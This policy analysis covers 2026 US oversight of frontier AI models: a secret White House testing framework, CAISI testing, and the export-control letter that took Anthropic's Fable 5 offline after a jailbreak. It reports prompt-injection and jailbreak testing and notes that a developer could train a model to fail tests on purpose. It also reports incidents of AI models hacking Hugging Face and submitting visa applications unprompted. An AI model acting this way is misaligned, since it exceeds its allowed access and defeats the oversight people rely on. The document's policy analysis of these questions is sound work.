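OpenAI went through a rough version of this process before the framework existed. It had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month when the White House offices of the National Cyber Director and the science adviser asked it to release the model first to a small group of approved partners. Axios called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

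The limited preview began on 26 June with around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). CAISI ran more tests while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July.

Accounts conflict on how voluntary this was. OpenAI said publicly that it had limited the preview at the government's request and had "shared" the partners' participation with officials. Chief executive Sam Altman wrote to staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). A source told Axios that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI a green light, a White House official objected that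 "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies".

The official was right about the law, but OpenAI agreed to the request two weeks after a Commerce Department letter had led Anthropic to take two models offline. It would have been reckless to assume that refusing carried no risk. From the companies' side, the two cases look less different than they do in Fortune (2026), which described OpenAI as complying voluntarily and Anthropic as complying under compulsion. OpenAI called the limited preview the strongest path to wide availability, but said such government access should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders.

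The episode delayed OpenAI by about two weeks. Its benefits are harder to judge, since Axios's account of the release mentions no flaw that the extra tests found. Officials wanted to hold GPT-5.6 back even though OpenAI had rated it below "critical", the highest level of cyber danger on the company's own scale, which suggests that the government's worries begin below that level.

### The unpublished framework

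On 3 August the White House said it had completed the framework by its 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials briefed invited companies. Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller firms as attendees, and AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* adds Google. Attending a briefing does not commit a company to anything, and there is no public list of the companies that have joined the framework.

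The officials told the companies that only participants would see the details. Axios's sources for *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) did not know who the trusted partners would be or whether foreign governments could qualify. The White House had still not released the framework on 10 September, when CBS News published Watson's *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

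Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, sued federal agencies under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the framework (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The government soon released 132 pages, nearly all of them blacked out. The critic Gary Marcus learned little from them beyond the names of two officials who took part in the discussions (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The two sides reached an agreement in September on producing documents, but the Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to release the main ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

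There is also no public list of covered frontier models. The table lists the main cases since June in which the government saw a model early or a developer released one in stages because of cyber risk.

| Model | Date (2026) | What is publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | June | After the Commerce Department's letter took them offline, the government worked with Anthropic on their security before they returned |
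| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | June to July | Briefings, CAISI tests and a limited preview at the government's request |
| Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber | July | Google said on 21 July that it had given the government access before release |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | September | OpenAI rated it "critical" for cyber risk and released it first to businesses, so that they could fix vulnerabilities |

The first three cases came before the framework was complete. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) attributes the limited release of GPT-6 Astra to OpenAI's own assessment. The best-documented government reviews therefore all took place under improvised arrangements, so they are weak evidence of how the framework works.

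### CAISI and the NSA

CAISI's agreements are older than the order and cover more kinds of risk. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first two in August 2024, when the body was still the AI Safety Institute, and promised access to major new models before and after release. The May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI cover testing before and after release, and joint research. Developers may hand over models with safeguards reduced or removed, and testers can work in classified facilities, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Specialists from other agencies can join through the TRAINS Taskforce.

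In December 2024 the institute and its British counterpart published results from their pre-release tests of OpenAI's o1. The model solved 45% of 40 public cybersecurity exercises, while the best earlier model in the comparison solved 35%. The score is a useful measure of progress, but it is weak evidence about whether o1 could break into a well-defended network, since such exercises are small and self-contained.

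In September 2025 CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The American models led on most of them, especially in software engineering and cyber tasks. The gap in security was wider. CAISI's testers hid malicious instructions in material that AI agents read while working. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents built on the leading American models. When the testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly harmful requests, compared with 8% for the American models. All of these models were already on the market, so CAISI could use the results to warn users but not to change a release.

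Testing can also lead directly to fixes. OpenAI reported in 2025 that CAISI had found two previously unknown security holes in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with hidden instructions could take over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the holes within one business day. This is probably the best public evidence for giving government testers access, and the arrangement did not involve a designation or a 30-day period.

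The order gives CAISI a smaller role than this record might suggest. The other agencies consulted its parent body, NIST, when they designed the benchmark and the framework, and the NSA director doesn't have to consult any Commerce official on a designation. CAISI still did the testing on GPT-5.6, and it also works on dangers that the cyber benchmark leaves out. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry, through a partnership with the centre.

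After Trump replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Burke, 2026) reports that CAISI hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now acting director. CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and by August members of Congress were asking why it had stopped publishing its evaluations. The article also reports that CAISI's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials there, according to *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Bueno Rebolledo, 2026). A White House official attributed the plan to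 coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

Some critics fear that the White House will soften findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money. Both could happen, and outsiders could not tell whether either had unless the evaluations were published.

In September the White House also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until it had taken steps to secure American systems, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). It had dropped the request by 11 October, The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported. The reversal was sensible because the British institute has far more money than CAISI, and a second team of testers may catch what the first one misses.

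### Who checks the NSA?

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. If the benchmark is badly designed, no outsider could notice. She proposes that the Defense Department bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. They have the secure facilities and staff, and they do not depend on money from AI developers. The government would still make the final decision. She also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners.

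The NSA is well qualified for the job because few organisations know as much about real cyberattacks. But it also has a conflict of interest, because it breaks into foreign networks to gather intelligence and a model that finds unknown software flaws would help it do so. Three days after signing the order, Trump told the national security agencies in a separate memorandum to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. Liu's proposal would help with technical mistakes but less with this conflict, because the research centres work for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, would go further. She argues that oversight "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

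### Developers who stay away

The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part. Companies outside the August briefing may stay away because they do not know what they would be agreeing to, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). Foreign developers have even less reason to join. Early access would help most with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because developers cannot recall them after release.

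Senator Josh Hawley wants to make reviews compulsory. His bill with Senator Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department evaluate advanced models, as Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reported. By contrast, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was building a "de facto licensing regime" that could be more arbitrary and burdensome than anything under Biden.

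Both can be right, about different companies. A large American laboratory that needs the government's goodwill can hardly refuse, as the GPT-5.6 case showed, while a developer with no such ties can ignore the framework. A statute could address both problems by specifying who must submit a model, how long the review may last and how to appeal, but Congress has not passed one.

### Risks that a hacking test misses

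A model that is mediocre at hacking but very good at helping someone make a pathogen would not be a covered frontier model. Biden's order named biological weapons and evasion of human control as well as cyberattacks. The Congressional Research Service sees a shift under Trump from AI safety, such as making models act on human values, to security.

For general-purpose models, the gap may be narrower than it looks. Models that get much better at programming tend to get better at science too, so the cyber threshold would probably cover many models that are dangerous in biology. CAISI can also test for other dangers under its own agreements. This does little to close the gap for specialised biology models.

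Alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developer and users intend, is a harder problem for the framework. In July 2026 OpenAI's models hacked into the AI company Hugging Face, and Anthropic later confirmed three similar incidents, as Forlini reported. A cyber benchmark can show that a model is capable of such an attack, but testing whether it will carry one out without being told to requires watching its behaviour over many ordinary tasks. Developers do some of this themselves. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra through a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found that it drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Section 3 does not require any federal agency to check such results.

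### Does the framework need to be secret?

The government has good reasons to keep the test secret. A developer who knew the tasks could train a model to do well on them or, more relevant here, to fail them and stay under the threshold. Foreign governments might also learn from the tasks which kinds of attack the NSA worries about or knows how to carry out.

These reasons for secrecy do not apply to the framework. The government could publish how to apply, how long a decision takes, what protects a developer's secrets and how it picks partners without revealing any test tasks. Trump classified the benchmarking process but not the framework. A White House official accepted this distinction in comments to Axios, but added that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

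Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling". Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead lawyer in the case, told Marcus that secret terms known only to a few powerful people are "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse", and for mistakes that openness would prevent. The government has not answered this publicly. Early access to a strong model is valuable to a bank or a security company, and without published criteria, a rival that was denied access cannot tell whether officials had a good reason.

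## Can the Commerce Department take an AI model off the market?

No statute gives the Commerce Department a general power to recall an AI model. But on 12 June 2026, the department told Anthropic that the company needed an export licence before any foreigner could use its two newest models. Anthropic switched both off for everyone within hours. The department withdrew the demand 18 days later, before any court had ruled on it.

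### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5, the version for the general public, came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block potentially harmful hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its limited-access programme for cyber defence.

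Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a jailbreak for Fable 5, meaning a way past its safeguards. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, relayed the finding to officials. On Friday 12 June the administration pressed Anthropic to take the model down. Anthropic kept it running and at 5:21 that afternoon received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

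Lutnick wrote that Anthropic must apply for a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person "wherever located" (quoted in NewsTimes, 2026). Foreign persons include people living in the United States who are neither citizens nor permanent residents, so the requirement covered some of Anthropic's staff. Axios reported that a breach would bring financial penalties.

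Anthropic could legally have kept serving Americans, but it suspended both models for everyone because, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Users lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m. A company that already knew its customers' citizenship could have kept serving Americans, though the restriction would still have been painful.

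Two days later, more than 120 cybersecurity and technology professionals asked the government to lift the controls, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. On 26 June Lutnick partly did so. He wrote that talks with Anthropic had brought "significant progress", Fortune (2026) reported, and he let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again without a licence, but Fable 5 stayed offline. The exemption also covered the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's. It applied to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

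On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models in a letter to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quoted the letter.

### What Anthropic agreed to

While the models were offline, Anthropic worked closely with the government to train a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. The new classifier also blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests than the old one did.

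CAISI tested both versions. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers found both the old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards that had alarmed other officials, although strong safeguards can still have a vulnerability.

Anthropic also promised to give officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It promised to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work with other developers on a voluntary security standard. Some of these commitments continue testing that the company had already been doing for nearly two years, and no rule or statute requires it to keep them.

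### Two accounts of 12 June

David Sacks, a presidential adviser and former White House AI czar, gave the administration's account the next day. He wrote that the government had warned Anthropic about the jailbreak and that chief executive Dario Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks said the government had imposed the export control "reluctantly", and he wanted it lifted as soon as Anthropic fixed the flaw. He thought the danger was serious, and wrote that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

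In his letter, Lutnick instead emphasised the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), but he did not explain what evidence he had. An unnamed official gave Axios a third reason, that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. This reason fits badly with Sacks's account, because Anthropic could not have met that condition by fixing Fable.

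Anthropic denied that there was much to fix. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the jailbreak as narrow, and the software flaws it had revealed as minor and already known. In Axios's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source at the company said the government had called at 1 p.m., given it 90 minutes to take the models down and offered no details of the threat. An official told Axios that the two sides had talked for hours.

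Anthropic later repeated the exercise with other models, and several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. In one case Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to write code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same. In Anthropic's view, the technique had only got requests in the "safety margin" past the classifiers. These requests are probably harmless, but the classifiers block them as a precaution.

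Neither the government nor Anthropic disputes that the jailbreak worked or that Anthropic left Fable online after officials asked for its removal. They still disagree about how dangerous the jailbreak was, how much the government told the company, and whether Anthropic refused to fix the problem or only refused to act before seeing evidence. Anthropic's account of the danger is more specific, and anyone with Amazon's report could check it by giving the same task to the other models.

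Some observers suspected that the export control reflected a grudge against Anthropic. The Pentagon had already labeled the company a supply-chain risk. A federal judge in California called that designation unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*), but a divided appeals panel in Washington upheld it (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth openly celebrated the export control. But officials also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 the same month, so they were probably worried about more than one company's models.

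### How a licence requirement can arrive by letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports of goods, software and technology. The department's export-control bureau, BIS, carries out the act through the Export Administration Regulations. Lutnick cited one provision of the act and one of the regulations, as the law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

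**Section 4817 of the act** covers emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Subsection (b)(1) lets the department put interim controls on them and lists notice to a single person as an example, which helps the government. But the section also provides for consultation between agencies and for public notice when the department identifies a technology as emerging. Two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process. Their letter of 18 June, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), has 12 questions, including whether other companies' models had the same capability and whether the department had tested them against the same standard.

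Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House hearing in July that there had been no review by other agencies and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026). That reading of the law is easier to defend for Lutnick's other source of authority.

Section 744.22 of the regulations restricts exports that might help the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Under paragraph (b), BIS can send a company an "is-informed" letter saying that a particular export needs a licence because the risk of diversion to such users is unacceptable. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) describes how BIS has regularly used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, often before publishing a wider rule.

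Lutnick's letter was much broader. He used a provision about a short list of countries to restrict every foreigner, including citizens of close allies. The government's best defence is probably that a ban limited to users who admit to being in China would be easy to evade, because a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account in another country under a false identity. Even so, Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for a worldwide requirement on these grounds.

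The letter could also cover people inside the United States because of the rule on **deemed exports**. Under section 734.13 of the regulations, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States has exported it to that person's country. For example, if a California company gives secret chip designs to an Indian engineer on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to India. An Indian engineer with permanent residence doesn't count as a foreign person.

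BIS could impose all of this at once, because export controls are exempt from notice and comment.

### Is a prompt an export?

These provisions apply only if something has been exported. When a customer abroad sends a model a question over the internet and gets an answer back, the model's weights stay on servers that the developer controls. The table applies the older understanding of the rules, and then Lutnick's letter, to five simple cases.

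| What happens with Fable 5 | Older understanding | Under the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic copies the weights to a server in France | Probably an export | Licence needed |
| A Canadian employee on a work visa opens the weight files in San Francisco | Probably a deemed export | Licence needed |
| A customer in Toronto sends a prompt and reads the answer | Not an export | Licence needed |
| A foreign student on a visa in Texas does the same | Not an export | Licence needed |
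| A permanent resident in Texas does the same | Not an export | No licence needed |

The letter departed from the older understanding in the third and fourth cases, which cover nearly all of Fable's foreign users. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely is not an export as long as no technology or source code is transferred. Cloud companies have relied on those opinions ever since, and BIS still had them on its website when Lutnick sent the letter.

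The regulations support the same conclusion. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that a "release" must reveal the technology itself, and that potential access is not enough. Chatting with Fable does not reveal its weights, design or source code.

The government could answer that a model's replies do reveal something about the model, since they make distillation possible: a rival asks the model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese developers do this. But the regulations exclude finished programs ("object code") from deemed exports, even though an engineer can work backwards from a finished program to its source code. The comparison isn't perfect, since distillation may well be easier than recovering source code. Still, it is hard to see how the risk of distillation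 could turn one question from one customer into an export of the whole model.

The government could also argue that the models' answers are exports. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers this argument plausible for particular kinds of dangerous output. It would not cover help with a spreadsheet. Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone make.

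In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to items already under export control. The bill was still pending at the end of June. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that lawmakers thought BIS lacked this power. It is reasonable evidence of that but not proof, because only one chamber had passed it and legislators sometimes spell out a power that an agency already has.

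### The rule on model weights

The Biden administration came closest to a general export control on AI models in January 2025, when BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule is best known for its worldwide limits on chip exports, but it also added an entry, 4E091, to the list of controlled items. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), the entry covered the weights of closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer would have needed a licence to send such weights abroad, but not to have the model answer a foreign customer's questions.

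BIS's rule covered cloud computing indirectly. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* explains that if an American cloud provider helped a Chinese-owned company train a model large enough to fall under 4E091, BIS presumed that an illegal export of the finished weights would follow. Even in this ambitious rule, BIS relied on a transfer of weights and did not treat access as an export in itself.

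The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. According to the law firm Pillsbury, companies had to judge for themselves how far to comply. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally removed the rule only on 19 November 2026, so the regulations still contained a control on model weights when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. He didn't rely on it, and it would not have helped him much, because it might have applied to foreign employees who handled the weights but not to the public.

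The November rule removed entry 4E091 along with most of the rest, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms. Despite the rule's title, its new licence requirements cover chips and the data centres that use them, not conversations with a model. By early December the department had published no general licence policy for AI models, and no second letter like the one Anthropic received had become public. Others may exist, because BIS sends these letters privately.

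As a more orderly alternative, Mayer Brown suggests that BIS use 0Y521, its temporary category for items it has just decided to control, to publish the technical features that make a model worrying. Every developer would then know the limit in advance.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

A customer brought the only known court challenge. Legion LegalTech, a litigation software start-up, was building Fable 5 into its product and employed developers who worked from Canada. On 23 June it sued in the federal court in Washington and asked the judge to vacate the letter. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company also planned to seek an injunction.

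Legion argued that the department had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, because no export classification covered access to a model in the cloud. It also argued that Fable and its answers were "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some emergency controls. The second argument was probably weaker, because that protection is part of IEEPA, the emergency powers act, and Lutnick had relied on a different statute.

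Legion dropped the case after the department lifted the controls, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the suit was really about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

So no judge has decided whether using a model remotely is an export. The government would probably have had trouble defending the letter as it applied to ordinary users, and less trouble as it applied to employees who handle the weights. But even a legally doubtful letter can be effective. Anthropic had to obey within hours, while a court would have needed weeks or months to rule.

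### Ten days after the no-licensing clause

Lutnick's letter did not break the no-licensing clause in Executive Order 14409, because that clause limits only what officials can do under the order's section on frontier models. An export licence also differs from a licence to release a model, since Lutnick did not require approval to release one to Americans.

The difference is smaller for developers than it looks, because a company that sells worldwide through one website cannot easily release a model to Americans alone. Under the clause, developers can decline the voluntary testing framework without breaking the law, but they have no assurance that a model will stay on the market after release. Recalling a model is more disruptive than blocking its release, because customers have already built products on it.

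### Should the government be able to block a model?

Anthropic supports such a power in principle. Shortly before the letter arrived, Amodei argued in an essay that the government "should have the power to block or deter deployment" of a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. On the night of the shutdown, the company repeated that it wanted the government to have such a power, under a transparent and fair process set by statute, and complained that Lutnick's action was neither transparent nor fair.

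The main argument for a blocking power is that a developer may misjudge its own model. In June, the blogger thezvi sympathised with Anthropic in *The Once And Future Fable #2* but warned that a company will probably one day insist everything is fine and be "very, very wrong". Its executives will also be under heavy commercial pressure to believe it.

Export law is also a poor substitute. A developer that can verify citizenship could keep selling a dangerous model to Americans, including criminals. The regulations make an exception for software that is already in wide circulation, and the Diffusion Rule left out models with public weights, so the department has the least power over models that nobody can recall. Without a better law, according to Just Security, officials may have little choice but to send more one-off directives in private.

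The strongest objection to the standard is that no developer can make a model that resists every jailbreak. Anthropic warned that blocking every model with a narrow jailbreak would halt nearly all new releases. Reddie, who studies security policy at Berkeley, agrees that perfect resistance is unattainable at present. Review before release would not remove the problem either. Anthropic says the American and British governments helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, in an effort that took thousands of hours in all, and Amazon's researchers still found a gap within days.

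Blocking a model also has security drawbacks. Defenders used Mythos 5 to find flaws before attackers did, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the model's removal had set back allies' cyber defences too. An administration could also abuse a blocking power for political ends by using it against a company it dislikes. Even a justified block would look suspicious if officials kept their reasons secret.

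A workable law therefore needs a test of how severe a jailbreak is that people outside the government can apply. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. They would score a jailbreak on how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it.

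Anthropic's evidence suggests that Amazon's technique would score close to zero on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same work. The technique would score high if Sacks was right about a cyber weapon. Government testers could probably settle this within days by running the same task on several models. Congress could let officials suspend a model for roughly that long on preliminary evidence, then require them to prove their case or lift the suspension. This would suit a model like Fable, which its developer can switch off and back on. For a model with public weights, officials would have to make their case before release.

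## Do voluntary commitments to the White House change what companies do?

A president can also ask companies for promises. These need no statute and give nobody grounds to sue the government, but a company that breaks them faces no penalty. Biden obtained eight promises from leading AI companies in 2023, and Trump obtained a different set in September 2026. Judging by the 2023 promises, companies mostly do what they already had reasons to do, and publish too little for outsiders to check whether they do the rest.

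### The September accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The six were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which both signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign the accord.

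The accord followed a run of incidents in which models reached outside systems during testing. Anthropic had reported four such cases, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed their own (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

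Under the accord, a company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and after release. They should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
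3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that problems get fixed.

Large companies organise their financial controls in much the same way, but the law sets many of the standards for finance. Under the accord, the companies will set the standards themselves. They promised to meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices, although meetings among rivals can raise antitrust questions. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties, and no company has to publish its audit results. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

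The same day, Trump signed his order on the term "super intelligence" and called on Congress to write it into law, Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The order puts no duties on AI companies.

### What the signatories have done since

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the six companies met the Super Intelligence Force, Trump's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates they agreed on.

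| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | To set up its own safety-monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and announce when and how it will introduce technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | To adopt minimum standards for those controls, and to try to convene a committee of independent directors that will check whether the company is keeping to the accord |

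Some of the commitments will be easy to meet, since the leading developers have had safety teams for years and OpenAI set up a board committee on safety in 2024. An outside audit of a company's controls would be a bigger change, but the companies have set no date for finishing one, and by early December none appeared to have publicly named an auditor. Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that no one has defined the "critical areas" the controls must cover.

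The task force has also told AI companies to report incidents, which the four layers leave out, and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). In October a State Department spokesman said that a model Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications. That incident prompted the task force's first "action", according to Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. The task force has no statutory power to punish a company that does not report an incident, though the companies know from Anthropic's experience in June that other parts of the government have such powers.

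### The promises of 2023

Seven companies signed Biden's voluntary AI commitments in July 2023, eight more signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Of the six companies in Trump's accord, only xAI had not signed Biden's commitments. Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, but the commitments were separate from the order and stayed in place.

| Subject | Commitments of July 2023 | Accord of September 2026 |
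|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those more powerful than any yet released | Frontier models, in training and in use |
| Dangerous abilities | Red-team tests for weapons, cyber, autonomy and societal risks | Internal controls for cyber, biological and chemical risks |
| Unintended access to outside systems | No specific promise | Controls to prevent it |
| Outside scrutiny | External red-teamers, and rewards for people who report flaws | An independent auditor or evaluator |
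| Checks inside the company | No checking team or board committee | Both |
| Sharing information | With governments and other companies, about risks and attacks on safeguards | Regular meetings on standards |
| Theft of model weights | Protection against intruders and insiders | Not in the four layers |
| Labels for AI-made sound and images | Tools to show where content came from | Not in the four layers |
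| Wider public benefit | Research on societal risks, and AI for problems such as cancer and climate change | Not in the four layers |
| Public reports | On abilities, limits and safety tests | None |
| Later laws | The commitments last until regulation covers the same issues | Laws may follow |
| Penalties | None | None |

Companies that signed commitments in 2026 promised less about what they would do than the 2023 signatories had, and more about who would check it. That should help with a weakness of the 2023 commitments, which included no way to monitor whether companies kept them. But the companies dropped the promise to report publicly, so the new checks will mostly inform people inside each company.

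### How well did companies keep them?

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough attempt to find out whether the commitments change what companies do, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoted from the text, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two of the researchers independently scored each company on each indicator, giving 480 scores each. They agreed on 76% of these and settled the rest with their co-authors.

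The 16 companies averaged 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 out of 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%) and Google (77%). Meta scored 67% and Nvidia 50%. Apple scored lowest, at 13%, though it signed a year later than most.

Companies scored best where disclosure had little downside for them. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps promote their products. They averaged only 17% on protecting model weights, and 11 scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but with 11 zeros and no full marks it could not have exceeded 21%.) Eight companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, which is surprising because such rewards work only if people know about them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared confidential information with the government, which they did through their agreements with the AI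 Safety Institute.

A low score does not prove that a company broke its commitment. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish, and a company may protect its model weights well and have good security reasons to say little about how. Other scores are probably too high. The 92% average for labelling AI-made content includes companies that make no audio or image models and so got full marks automatically. Wang and her colleagues also gave credit for any reasonable step, even if the company's other actions conflicted with it.

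The study also cannot show what companies would have done without the commitments. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, but the researchers suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that four of the signatories founded in July 2023, provides some indirect evidence of an effect. It has published technical reports partly to help its members meet voluntary commitments, and its six members took the top six places in the study. But they were also among the richest companies, with the most to gain from a good reputation in Washington, so membership may explain little of the difference.

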